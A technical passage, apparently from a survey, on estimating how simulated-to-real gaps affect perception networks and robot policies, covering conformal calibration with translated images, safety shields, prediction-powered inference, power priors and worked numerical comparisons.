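Chenni and colleagues change only the calibration images. They use an *image translation* model, a neural network that makes a picture look like those in another collection, to make each rendered image resemble the laboratory photographs. The original label is still correct as long as the satellite stays in the same place in the picture. The team computes the scores on the translated images and sets the new threshold from those scores, without any labelled photographs.

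They tried two translation models. CycleGAN learns to translate in both directions and has to recover the original image after translating it and translating it back, which encourages it to preserve the content. DUNIT also detects objects and translates them separately from the background. They trained a separate version of each model for Lightbox and Sunlamp.

With either model, coverage exceeds the required level at permitted miss rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. At 10% it is about 93.5% on Lightbox and 92–93% on Sunlamp. Silent failures never exceed 3.3% of the images, down from a worst case of 43.5%, though these two figures come from different lighting. At a permitted miss rate of 10%, CycleGAN cuts silent failures from 8.0% to 2.9% on Lightbox and from 18.1% to 2.9% on Sunlamp.

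The sets become much larger, though. In the two example photographs, the median disk radius at 10% grows from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111. The average of the poses sampled from a set also becomes less accurate. With CycleGAN, its median position error on Lightbox rises from 2.6 cm to 11.8 cm.

A set can have perfect coverage and still be too large to be useful for docking. Yang and Pavone also calculate how far the true pose could be from the average pose. For some of their images, the limit on the rotation error was 180°, which excludes no orientation. Chenni and colleagues do not calculate these limits, so it is unclear from their results how many of the sets that contain the true pose are small enough for docking.

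They suggest a moderate miss rate as a compromise. At a 30% miss rate, the average pose is about as accurate as with the original calibration, and coverage is still about 92% on Lightbox and 88% on Sunlamp. But engineers know these figures only because the laboratory photographs have labels. Without labels, they would have to plan for 70% coverage.

### Testing the remedy

Coverage of 92% where 70% was specified is safe, but it shows that the translated images are not exchangeable with the photographs. Exchangeable images would give almost exactly 70% with a calibration set of reasonable size. At a permitted miss rate of 5%, coverage with CycleGAN is instead below the specified 95%, at 94.5% and 93.7%. Chenni and colleagues suggest that most photographs have scores well below the thresholds, but that the network fails so severely on a few that their scores exceed every threshold tested.

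The shortfall at 5% is small, but a safety argument may need a miss rate of 1% or less. At that level the result depends on rare, severe failures, and the experiments don't test miss rates below 5%.

Translation also has to preserve the satellite's geometry. If a model moves an antenna by five pixels, the label is five pixels off and the score usually includes an error that the network didn't make. This would tend to make the sets too large, which is wasteful but fairly safe. Leaving out a difficulty, such as a reflection that hides an antenna, is more dangerous because the threshold may then be too low. Chenni and colleagues show two rendered images in which the silhouette and antennas stay in place after translation. They also find that the Sunlamp translations overexpose parts of the satellite, which makes some points harder to locate and may explain some of the excess coverage.

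The translation models learned the look of each kind of lighting from the same unlabelled photographs that later served as the test, an advantage they might not have on a mission. Park and D'Amico object to a similar use of unlabelled images in training because no images of the target from orbit exist until the servicer gets there. Calibration is somewhat easier to postpone because it produces only a single number, $\tau$. A servicer could wait at a safe distance, send its first images to the ground and receive a new threshold a few days later. But those images would show a distant target in the light of those few days, and the satellite may look quite different up close.

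### From the laboratory to orbit

The "real" images in all these tests are photographs of a mock-up. They have accurate labels, so a mission team could calibrate on them instead of on translated renderings. The experiment treats these laboratory images as if they came from orbit, so it doesn't use their labels for calibration. For a mission, the gap that matters is between the laboratory and space, and Park and D'Amico note that an inexpensive mock-up has different materials and surfaces from the actual satellite.

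Their 25 flight images give a rough idea of this gap. The table shows the average orientation error of three networks, which differ mainly in their backbone, the part that extracts features from the image. EfficientNet-B5 is also the backbone Chenni and colleagues use.

| Backbone | Rendered | Lightbox | Sunlamp | Orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B5 | 0.58° | 3.79° | 5.26° | 2.12° |
| MobileNetV3-L | 0.91° | 8.19° | 14.29° | 2.46° |
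| HRFormer-S | 0.94° | 6.77° | 10.60° | 37.88° |

For the first two networks, the flight images were easier than the laboratory ones. HRFormer-S did better than MobileNetV3-L in both kinds of laboratory light but far worse in orbit, probably because it got a few of the 25 flight images almost completely wrong. A team choosing between these two networks by their laboratory results would have picked the one that did worse in orbit. Twenty-five images are too few to show how often this would happen, but this reversal is a reason not to assume that coverage measured in the laboratory will hold in space.

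### What survives of the guarantee

The geometric step survives any change of lighting. If all 11 true points lie in their disks, the true pose is in the set. The 90% does not survive, and Chenni and colleagues say plainly that their coverage on SPEED+ is an empirical result and guarantees nothing for other satellites or lighting. They do give a bound that applies without exchangeability:

$$\Pr(\text{truth in set}) \ge 1-\alpha-d$$

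Here $d$ is the total variation distance between the score distributions on translated and real images, or the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Calculating $d$ requires labelled real images, but the published results put a lower limit on it. At a permitted miss rate of 30%, about 70% of the translated images have scores below the threshold, compared with 92.1% of the Lightbox photographs, so $d$ is at least 0.22. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the bound guarantees at most 68% coverage, although measured coverage is 93.6%.

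The same formula gives a standard correction. If engineers know that $d$ is at most 0.05, they can calibrate for 95% coverage and still have 90% after the shift. The correction widens the sets by as much as the worst permitted shift requires. It can't work for a 90% target when $d$ is 0.22, because the calibration level would have to be 112%.

That verdict is too harsh, because most of the 0.22 comes from translated images being harder than real ones, which does no harm. An allowance for harmful differences alone could be much smaller. At the levels Chenni and colleagues report for CycleGAN, coverage never falls more than 1.3 points short. But engineers would need around 600 independent labelled photographs to measure the largest shortfall across all levels to within five points at 95% confidence, and they could calibrate directly on those photographs instead.

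Another correction *reweights* the calibration images. Suppose the target is backlit in half of them but will be backlit 80% of the time during the mission. Each backlit image then gets a weight of 1.6 and each of the others a weight of 0.4, and the threshold comes from the weighted scores. The coverage guarantee still holds if the weights are right and the network's errors within each kind of view stay the same.

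Reweighting therefore suits a change in the mix of views, such as the difference between the random poses of SPEED+ and a planned approach, but it doesn't help with a change in appearance. If every rendered image is recognisably rendered, no calibration image resembles the real ones, so there is nothing to give more weight to. Engineers could use translation for the appearance and reweighting for the mix of poses, but the guarantee would still depend on how good the translation is.

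A few labelled real images would strengthen the guarantee more than any number of translated ones. If the 25 flight images were exchangeable with those of a later approach, the 24th smallest of their scores would be a valid threshold for 90% coverage. With 95% confidence, that particular threshold would cover more than about 82% of the later images. In practice, images from a single flight probably share much of their lighting, and the next mission will have a different target.

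The servicer could also make its own labels during the approach. Park and D'Amico have proposed continuing the network's training in orbit, using as labels the poses from the navigation filter, which combines many successive estimates. These labels are risky for calibration because the filter relies on the same network. If a misleading view biases both in the same direction, the network's error will look small when it is large.

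### A shield that relies on the sets

A set of possible states is a natural input for a shield, a program that blocks unsafe commands. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* describes a shield for a simulated taxiing robot. The shield permits a command only if that command is safe for every state in the conformal set. Raising the required coverage from 95% to 99.5% makes the sets larger, so the robot fails less often but gets stuck more often because no command is safe for every state in the set.

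The paper does not prove even a guarantee for a single command, because the calibration images do not come from the shielded robot, and the shield changes which states the robot visits. This problem is unrelated to weather or cameras. The paper proposes collecting new images with the shield in place and calibrating again, but each new threshold changes the shield and therefore the states visited. Whether repeating this process converges is an open question.

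Lost coverage can make such a shield block safe commands and permit unsafe ones. Suppose an aircraft is at the far left of the taxiway, but the conformal set contains only states at the far right. The shield will block a right turn, which is the one command that would bring the aircraft back, and permit a left turn. An empty set also needs a special rule, because every command is safe "for all states in the set" if the set has no states. A shield that applied the definition literally would then permit any command.

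For a servicer, the rate of silent failures matters more than the coverage, because the servicer can abort when a set is empty. If an approach involves 20 decisions, each based on one independent image, the chance of at least one silent failure is 98% under Sunlamp lighting, with a permitted miss rate of 10% and calibration on rendered images. With CycleGAN it is still 44%. Many of these failures would be harmless, since a command can be safe both for the poses in the set and for the true one. If the failures come in runs, as TaxiNet's errors did, they will affect fewer approaches, but in those approaches the shield may go without a correct set for too long to recover.

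## Robot manipulation: estimating real performance from many simulated and few real trials

A laboratory with a robot arm can collect the real data that a space mission lacks, but only slowly, because someone has to place an object, start the robot, record the result and reset the scene for each trial. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) note in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that most studies therefore report only about 20 to 40 real trials. They present SureSim, which estimates a robot's real performance from many simulated trials and a few real ones.

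SureSim evaluates whole policies rather than perception abstractions. Each policy is a neural network that turns camera images directly into arm movements, so it has no state estimate to compare with a label, and the only measurement is a score for how well the robot did its task. The statistics still apply to perception because an error rate is also an average score. If each image from one state scores 1 when a perception network is wrong and 0 when it is right, the average is the network's error rate in that state.

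### Correcting the simulated average

Suppose a robot's score in each situation lies between 0 and 1, and engineers want its average $\mu$ over all the situations in its ODD. Let $Y(X)$ be the real score in situation $X$ and $f(X)$ the score in a simulated copy of it. The engineers run $n$ situations both ways, which gives them $n$ pairs, and another $N$ situations in simulation only. *Prediction-powered inference* takes the simulated average and adds the average difference between real and simulated scores over the pairs:

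$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(X'_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y(X_i)-f(X_i)\big)$$

Statisticians call the second term the *rectifier*. In an invented example, a robot succeeds in 60% of 10,000 simulated situations. In 50 paired situations, it succeeds 35 times in reality (70%) and 28 times in simulation (56%). The rectifier is the difference of 14 percentage points, and adding it to 60% gives an estimate of 74%. This is higher than the 70% measured in the real trials because the 50 situations were apparently a little harder than average, with a simulated success rate of 56% compared with 60% overall.

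The simulator's bias cancels because its expected score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{\mu}] = \mathbb{E}[f] + \mathbb{E}[Y] - \mathbb{E}[f] = \mathbb{E}[Y] = \mu$$

This works for any simulator, even one that returns random scores. A bad simulator makes the estimate less precise. The two averages come from separate situations, so their variances add up:

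$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y-f)}{n}$$

With enough simulated trials, the first term is close to zero and nearly all the variance comes from the pairs. Real trials alone give a variance of $\mathrm{Var}(Y)/n$. The simulator therefore helps only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do.

### What simulated trials are worth

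Engineers can reduce the influence of a poor simulator by giving it a weight $\lambda$. With $\bar{Y}_n$ and $\bar{f}_n$ for the average scores over the pairs and $\bar{f}_N$ for the average over the other simulations, the estimate becomes

$$\hat{\mu}_\lambda = \bar{Y}_n + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_N-\bar{f}_n)$$

The bracket is zero on average, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight. A weight of 0 ignores the simulator and a weight of 1 gives the previous formula. This is an old technique called *control variates*, which Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, built into prediction-powered inference. Let $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_f$ be the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores and $\rho$ their correlation. With unlimited simulation, the variance is

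$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}_\lambda) = \frac{1}{n}\big(\sigma_Y^2 - 2\lambda\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_f + \lambda^2\sigma_f^2\big)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero gives the best weight, $\lambda = \rho\,\sigma_Y/\sigma_f$, and a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2\,(1-\rho^2)}{n}$$

Real trials alone would need $n/(1-\rho^2)$ trials to reach the same variance as $n$ pairs. The next table shows the equivalent number of real trials for 100 pairs with unlimited simulation. The middle column assumes that real and simulated scores have the same spread.

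| Correlation | Worth with a weight of 1 | Worth with the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 62 | 104 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 167 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 500 | 526 |
| 0.95 | 1,000 | 1,026 |

A correlation of 0.7 only about doubles the effective number of real trials, however many simulations the engineers run. The correlation of 0.61 in the track test with a pedestrian dummy would make 100 real trials as informative as 159. With a correlation of 0.2, the simulator adds almost nothing at the best weight, and using a weight of 1 has the same effect as discarding more than a third of the real trials.

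Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Sim2Val* that when the number of simulations is limited, $\rho^2$ in this formula must be multiplied by $N/(N+n)$. At a correlation of 0.7, 100 pairs and 1,000 further simulations give as precise an estimate as 180 real trials alone. Ten further simulations per real trial bring most of the possible gain, and beyond that engineers would do better to improve the correlation than to run more simulations.

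### Toy food on a table

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim with a Franka Panda robot arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They recreated the arm, cameras and table in the simulator ManiSkill3 and used software to turn a single photograph of each object into a 3D model. For the additional simulations, they took more than 2,100 other objects from an online repository.

They evaluated two policies. The first was a diffusion policy, which generates a movement by gradually removing noise from a random one. It had learned to put a tomato on a plate from 200 demonstrations, and they tested it on the same task with other objects. The second was $\pi_0$, a general-purpose robot model that they had trained further to put seven kinds of object into a box. The robot scored 1 for completing the task and got partial credit for completing part of it, such as 0.5 for a successful grasp.

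Two steps raised the correlation without extra real trials. The policy used the same random seed in reality and in simulation, and each simulated score was an average over 20 starting positions within a 2 cm square around the real starting position. A single simulated run would have been a poor predictor, because moving an object slightly can turn a success into a failure.

The next table shows the results for 60 pairs at 90% confidence, with 700 additional simulations for the diffusion policy and 2,100 for $\pi_0$.

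| Policy | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| $\pi_0$, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| $\pi_0$, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the diffusion policy, adding simulated trials narrowed the confidence interval from a width of 0.187 to 0.16. Reaching that width with real trials alone would have taken about 82 objects instead of 60, assuming the width shrinks with the square root of the number of objects. Each object's real score was an average over five runs, so the 22 extra objects would have required about 110 more robot runs.

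The ratio of the variances in the table, 0.104 to 0.054, suggests that 60 pairs should be worth about 116 real trials, not 82. Part of the gain is probably lost in making the interval valid for small samples. Such an interval has to allow for rare extreme values, and the difference between two scores can range from −1 to 1, while a single score ranges only from 0 to 1.

In the last row, SureSim's fixed weight of 1 doubled the variance of the estimate, because the differences between real and simulated scores had twice the variance of the real scores. The best weight would have been close to zero, which would have given about the same precision as the real trials alone.

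### A gain that came from one difficult position

The correlation is 0.59 in the $\pi_0$ experiment that includes the fourth starting position and −0.05 in the one that leaves it out, which is the only difference between the two. The robot scored 0.983 on average at the first three positions and 0.825 across all four, which implies a score of about 0.35 at the fourth if all four were equally common. The simulator correctly showed that the fourth position was hard, but not which objects would be difficult at the other three.

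The engineers could have used that information without a simulator. More than half of the variance at all four positions (0.075 of 0.138) comes from the difference between the fourth position and the rest. Running exactly 15 of the 60 trials at each position, instead of choosing positions at random, would remove this part and leave a variance of about 0.063, lower than the 0.090 with the simulator. These figures are rough because they come from published averages, but they suggest that planning the real trials well can reduce the number needed by more than simulation does.

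For perception, a correlation measured over a whole dataset can therefore be misleading. The simulator has to predict which images cause errors within a given state, because knowing which states are difficult does not make any single row of an abstraction more precise.

*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses the results so far to choose the camera angle, table height and object position for the next real trial, with a limit of 100 real trials. Badithela and colleagues suggest combining this idea with simulation by running more real trials where simulation and reality differ most.

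### Which situations the estimate covers

The bias cancels only if the pairs and the additional simulations are random samples of the same situations. Those situations must also come from the ODD for $\mu$ to describe it. SureSim's theory assumes that engineers draw one list of situations, simulate them all and randomly choose which ones to repeat in reality. Luo and colleagues note that real data collection often favours interesting or dangerous situations. Pairs from dry days can't correct a simulator's errors in rain.

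The estimate remains unbiased even when the simulated copies are inaccurate, as long as engineers make every copy in the same way. Inaccurate copies do lower the correlation and widen the interval. If engineers carefully adjust the copies of the 60 real scenes but leave the other 2,100 simulations unadjusted, the correction will be wrong for most of the simulations.

The kitchen experiments did not fully meet these conditions because the additional objects came from a repository. With four starting positions, $\pi_0$ averaged 0.820 in simulations of the real objects and 0.772 in simulations of the repository objects, so the repository objects were probably harder. SureSim's estimate comes to about 0.78, below the average real score of 0.825. Running more simulations wouldn't close this gap, because the rectifier compares simulated and real scores only for the real objects. Badithela and colleagues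 acknowledge the problem and say that no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists yet.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same kind of estimate for delicate manipulation tasks, but builds the simulated scenes with Gaussian splatting. *X4Val* (2026) relaxes the need for pairs by training a network on the few real results and a large amount of other data, then using the network's predictions as the control variate.

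### Valid intervals from a few dozen pairs

A textbook confidence interval assumes that the average score is normally distributed, which can be badly wrong for 60 scores that are mostly 0 or 1. SureSim instead uses a method based on betting. For each possible value of $\mu$, an imaginary gambler starts with one coin and bets that the value is wrong. If the value is right, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching ten coins. The method rules out every value against which the gambler reaches ten coins, and the remaining values form a 90% confidence interval that is valid for any sample size.

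Chen and Weng combine simulators with a version of this method in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (2026). Their version remains valid even if engineers check the interval after every trial and stop once it is narrow enough. With an ordinary interval, stopping at a favourable moment would raise the chance of a wrong answer. They demonstrate the method on synthetic examples.

The weight $\lambda$ causes a further problem because engineers usually have to estimate the correlation from the same few pairs. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe their weighted version as always improving on real data alone, but their proof applies only as the number of pairs grows without limit. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculate what happens with few pairs. For normally distributed scores and plenty of simulation, estimating the weight pays off only if

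$$|\rho| > \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}$$

With 60 pairs, the simulator helps only if the correlation exceeds 0.13, and a correlation of 0.2 is enough only with more than 27 pairs. Even a simulator uncorrelated with the real results raises the variance by only a little, less than 2% with 60 pairs.

Overconfidence is a more serious risk. The usual formula treats the estimated weight as exact, so the interval is always narrower than the one from real data alone, even when the estimate is worse. In a test on protein data with 20 labels, Mani and colleagues found that such intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. To correct this, engineers can estimate the weight on one half of the pairs, apply it to the other half, then swap the halves and average the results. They could also fix the weight in advance, for example from tests of an earlier policy.

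When errors are too rare to appear in the trials, no weighting of the simulated results can improve the estimate. Suppose a network makes no errors in a million simulated images, and none in 100 real images that are paired with simulated ones. The correlation between simulated and real scores can't be calculated, because neither set varies. The real error rate could still be as high as 3%, the same limit as without a simulator, and showing that it is below 1% would still take 299 real images. Simulation is therefore more useful for estimating moderate error rates, like those of TaxiNet in the dark, than for proving that a good network almost never fails.

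### A car and a four-legged robot

Luo and colleagues report a much larger reduction in real trials for a self-driving car. Their simulator uses neural scene reconstruction, so each recorded drive has a simulated counterpart. For drives through intersections, they estimated the average distance to the nearest other vehicle from 138 pairs of real and simulated drives and 781 additional simulations. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, and the variance of the estimate fell by 83%. Matching that precision with real drives alone would have taken 807 recordings.

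The correlation is probably high partly because the traffic largely determines this distance. A busy intersection brings other cars close in both versions, whether or not the perception system makes the same errors. The average is also a weak measure of safety, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge, since a car can average 10 m from other vehicles and still hit one occasionally.

The method hardly helped with a four-legged robot. The policy had learned to walk in simulation, and the team measured how closely the robot followed commanded speeds. In 200 pairs, the correlation between real and simulated errors was only 0.07, and the variance fell by 0.3%. The team then used 50 of the pairs to train a small model that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62.

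Luo and colleagues write that matching their best result without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests. Their variances, $2.048 \times 10^{-5}$ without simulation and $1.926 \times 10^{-5}$ with it, imply only about 6% more. The 38% seems to leave out the pairs used to train the model, which were no longer available for the estimate. Training on data from other settings keeps all the pairs available for the estimate, and it raised the correlation in an experiment with simulated driving.

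### Agreement between averages

Other robot studies report high correlations that engineers can't simply put into the formula. *REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated trials, covering three policies, seven tasks and five kinds of change, such as different lighting. How far the robot got with its task in simulation correlated strongly with how far it got in reality. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) replaces the simulator with a world model. After further training on real data, the model generated videos in which the success rates had a correlation of 0.87 with the real ones.

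The WEAVER figure compares success rates averaged over 20 trials per task, but the formula uses the correlation between individual trials. Suppose a robot succeeds 60% of the time at one task and 40% at another, both in reality and in simulation, but within each task the result of a simulated trial doesn't help predict the result of the matching real one. The real and simulated success rates then have a correlation of 1. If the tasks are equally common, the correlation between individual trials is 0.04, and adding simulated trials to 100 real ones makes the estimate only as precise as 100.2 real trials would.

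Such a simulator can still show which task is harder or which policy is better. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) similarly concludes that world models can rank policies correctly even when they are poor control variates.

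## One perception abstraction built from simulated and real images: a worked comparison

The arithmetic that corrects a robot's simulated success rate can also correct an entry in a confusion matrix. Nobody seems to have published a perception abstraction built this way, or by any other method that combines simulated and real images. But the statistical methods exist, and an example with invented numbers can show how much their results would differ.

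Take one row of an abstraction, for an aircraft that is centred on a taxiway and pointing straight ahead in one kind of light. Suppose engineers have three sets of labelled images:

- 10,000 simulated images, for which the network's estimate is correct 9,800 times (98%);
- 100 real images, for which it is correct 85 times (85%);
- a simulated copy of each of those 100 real images, for which it is correct 97 times (97%).

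Suppose also that for all three simulated copies the network gets wrong, it gets the real version wrong too. This is the best case for the simulator. All intervals are at the 95% level.

### Pooling, and real images alone

Pooling adds up the counts. With $x_{\text{sim}}$ correct estimates in $N$ simulated images and $x_{\text{real}}$ in $n$ real ones, the pooled rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{x_{\text{sim}}+x_{\text{real}}}{N+n} = \frac{9{,}800+85}{10{,}100} \approx 97.9\%$$

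The interval of 97.6% to 98.1% rests on the assumption that the network is right equally often on simulated and real images. If its accuracy on real images were 97.9%, the chance of 15 or more errors in 100 would be less than one in 100 million. The results on real images therefore rule out the assumption, but the pooled calculation does not test it.

The real images alone give an estimate of 85%, with a Clopper–Pearson interval from 76.5% to 91.4%. The interval assumes only that the 100 images are independent and typical of the state. If they all come from one sunny afternoon, even this interval is too narrow. Its main drawback is the number of real images needed to narrow it. Halving the width takes about 400 images for one state, and the abstraction needs a row for every state.

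### Simulation as a discounted prior

Medical statisticians have a similar problem when they want to combine a large old trial with a small new one. One of their tools is the *power prior*, which *From priors to performance* (2026) credits to Ibrahim and Chen in 2000. It raises the likelihood of the old data to a power $a_0$ between 0 and 1. For counts, this means that each old observation counts as a fraction $a_0$ of a new one. Starting from a uniform prior, the estimate for the row is

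$$\hat{p} = \frac{1+a_0x_{\text{sim}}+x_{\text{real}}}{2+a_0N+n}$$

| Weight $a_0$ | The 10,000 simulated images count as | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 84.3% | 76.7–90.7% |
| 0.001 | 10 | 85.5% | 78.5–91.4% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 91.1% | 86.8–94.6% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 96.7% | 95.6–97.7% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 97.9% | 97.6–98.1% |

The weight given to the simulated images determines the result. Even a weight of 0.01 gives them as much influence as the real images, and the resulting interval excludes the 85% that the engineers measured. Each interval is also calculated as if its weight were correct, so it leaves out the largest source of uncertainty, which is the choice of weight.

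Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives a formula for the weight that gives the best predictions of the new data on average:

$$a_0^* = \frac{d}{2ND+d}$$

Here $d$ is the number of free probabilities, which is 1 if an estimate is simply right or wrong, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the simulated and real distributions. For rates of 98% and 85%,

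$$D = 0.98\ln\frac{0.98}{0.85}+0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.15}\approx 0.099$$

The best weight is then about 0.0005, so the 10,000 simulated images count as five real ones and the estimate is 85%. As $N$ grows, the equivalent number of real images approaches $d/(2D)$, so a million simulated images would also count as five. Using all 10,000 at this weight is still better than picking five of them at random, because five images give a much noisier estimate of the simulated rate.

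The formula is circular, since $D$ depends on the real rate that the engineers want to find. This hardly matters in this example, because the simulated images are worth between 3 and 13 real ones for any real rate between 76.5% and 91.4%. Reznik also shows that using twice the best weight does little harm.

The circularity is a serious problem when the simulator is good. If 97 of the 100 real estimates had been correct, the real rate could be anywhere from 91.5% to 99.4%. The simulated images would be worth 13 real ones at 91.5%, about 250 at 97%, and the full 10,000 at 98%. A hundred real images are too few to distinguish these cases, so they can show that a simulator is bad but not that it is good enough to save much labelling.

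Engineers could treat the weight as another unknown and estimate it from the data. Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, prove for a broad class of models that the estimated weight goes to zero as the data grow if there is any discrepancy between the two sources. If the sources agree perfectly, the weight still doesn't settle at 1, which wastes good data. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) finds the same for normally distributed data and, approximately, for counts of successes and failures. Reznik considers the drop to zero correct, because a tiny weight on a huge dataset can still add as much information as a few observations.

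A mixture prior can discount the old data more sharply. It splits the initial weight between a prior based on the old data and a vague prior, then adjusts the split as new data arrive. If the engineers start with half on each, the 100 real images cut the simulation's weight to less than one in a million. The estimate is then 84.3%, the same as without the simulated images. This is safe here, but the engineers gained nothing from simulating.

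### Correcting the simulated rate with pairs

The paired correction that Badithela and colleagues use for robot arms takes the simulated rate and adds the difference between the real images and their copies:

$$\hat{p} = 98\% + (85\%-97\%) = 86\%$$

With a normal approximation, the interval is 79.6% to 92.4% for the combined estimate and 78.0% to 92.0% for the real images alone. The 10,000 simulated images and 100 carefully made copies therefore narrowed the interval from 14.0 to 12.8 percentage points, about as much as 21 more real images would have.

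This small gain depends on the favourable assumption that the three wrong copies belong to real images the network also got wrong. If they had belonged to real images it got right, the interval would be 78.0% to 94.0%, wider than without the simulator.

The simulator helps so little because it makes the task too easy. With an error rate of $q$ in simulation and a higher one of $p$ in reality, the correlation between simulated and real errors can't exceed

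$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{q(1-p)}{p(1-q)}}$$

With error rates of 3% in simulation and 15% on real images, the limit is 0.42. For every 100 images, the three simulated errors can match at most three of the fifteen real ones, however realistic they are. The engineers might therefore benefit more from a simulator that reproduces glare and dirt, and so causes more errors, than from one that renders clean scenes more accurately.

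They could also record more than right or wrong and train a small model to predict the real result, as Luo and colleagues did for the four-legged robot. For a taxiing network, the inputs might include the size of the simulated error in metres and the brightness of the image. If half of the 100 pairs are used for training, the model has to raise the correlation from 0.42 to above 0.77 to make up for their loss from the final average. The condition that Luo and colleagues publish is easier to meet because it leaves out this loss. Pairs from neighbouring states would be an easier source of training data, if the relation between simulated and real errors is similar there.

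As with the robot arm, the copies and the 10,000 other images must come from the same rendering process and show the same mix of situations. If the simulated rate is 98% for the large set and 97% for the copies only because the large set has softer lighting, the corrected rate is one percentage point too high.

A complete row also has to say what the network reports when it is wrong. The same correction works for each entry:

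| Estimate | Simulated | Real | Copies | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred, straight | 98% | 85% | 97% | 86% |
| Centred, heading left | 1% | 12% | 2% | 11% |
| Centred, heading right | 1% | 3% | 1% | 3% |

The corrected entries always add up to 100%, because the corrections add up to zero. A corrected entry can be negative, though. If an estimate made up 0.5% of the large set, 1% of the copies and none of the real images, its corrected probability would be −0.5%. The engineers would have to set it to zero and rescale the row, which introduces a small bias.

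### Reweighting the simulated images

Part of the gap may exist because difficult images are too rare in simulation. Suppose glare appears in 5% of the simulated images and 30% of the real ones. In simulation, the network is right on 79% of images with glare and 99% of the others, which gives the overall 98%. As with the backlit satellite, engineers can reweight the images to match the real mix:

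$$\hat{p} = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\text{real frequency of image } i\text{'s appearance}}{\text{simulated frequency}}$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if the estimate for image $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise. Images with glare get a weight of 6 and the others about 0.74, so the estimate becomes

$$0.7\cdot 99\%+0.3\cdot 79\% = 93\%$$

The engineers need to know which real images contain glare but not the aircraft's true position in them, so they can use ordinary camera recordings. This is therefore the easiest correction to make, and it reduces the 13-percentage-point gap between simulation and reality by 5 points.

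The interval is 91.9% to 94.1%, which again excludes the measured 85%. It is based on the assumption that the network makes errors equally often on simulated and real images with the same appearance. This assumption evidently fails here, perhaps because real glare hides more of the centreline than rendered glare does.

Reweighting also fails when a real appearance never occurs in simulation. Suppose a tenth of the real images show puddles and the simulator can't render any. If the network's rate on the other nine-tenths is 93%, its overall rate could be anywhere from 83.7% to 93.7%, depending on its rate on the puddle images. Rare appearances are also easy to overlook, since one that occurs in 1% of real images has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100.

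Badithela and colleagues raise a similar objection to earlier self-driving work, which used weighted simulations to estimate how safe a driving policy was. Engineers rarely know how often each situation occurs on real roads, so the estimate can be biased.

### Widening the simulated interval

Engineers who don't trust any correction can keep the simulated interval and widen it. The 10,000 simulated images alone give 97.7% to 98.3%. If the real rate differs from the simulated one by at most $\varepsilon$, the real rate lies between

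$$97.7\%-\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad 98.3\%+\varepsilon$$

with an upper limit of 100%. An $\varepsilon$ of 5 points gives 92.7% to 100%, and 15 points gives 82.7% to 100%. The first of these intervals would be wrong if the real rate is 85%.

Estimating $\varepsilon$ from the 100 real images makes the widening pointless. Those images are consistent with a real rate as low as 76.5%, so $\varepsilon$ has to be large enough to include that value, and the lower limit is then no better than the one from the real images alone. A bound on $\varepsilon$ adds information only if it comes from another source, such as tests of the same simulator in other states.

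Some published methods assume the bound. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) predicts during operation whether a system will meet its requirements. One of its examples is data from a detailed simulator and data from a real robot in a laboratory. It assumes a limit on the divergence between the two distributions and widens its predictions to match. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes the same assumption about the sim-to-real gap.

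If engineers allow a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01 from the simulated distribution, the real rate can fall from 98% to about 95.7%. Allowing for a fall to 85% requires a limit of 0.18. (Reznik's formula gives 0.099 because it takes the two distributions in the opposite order.) Without real data, few engineers could say from experience whether 0.01 or 0.18 is reasonable for a taxiway in the rain.

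### Simulation-gap functions

A single $\varepsilon$ has to cover the worst state, so it is too cautious everywhere else. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, use a limit that varies with the state and the command. They call it a *simulation-gap function*. If $f$ is a simple mathematical model of how a machine moves and $\hat{f}$ is a detailed simulator, the function $\gamma$ satisfies

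$$|\hat{f}_i(s,u)-f_i(s,u)| \le \gamma_i(s,u)$$

for every component $i$ of the state, such as an angle or a speed. They compute it as follows:

1. Choose a grid of states so that every possible state is within a distance $r$ of a grid point.
2. From each grid point and for each command, calculate the next state with both the model and the simulator.
3. Fit a function that is at least as large as every difference found, while keeping its maximum as small as possible.
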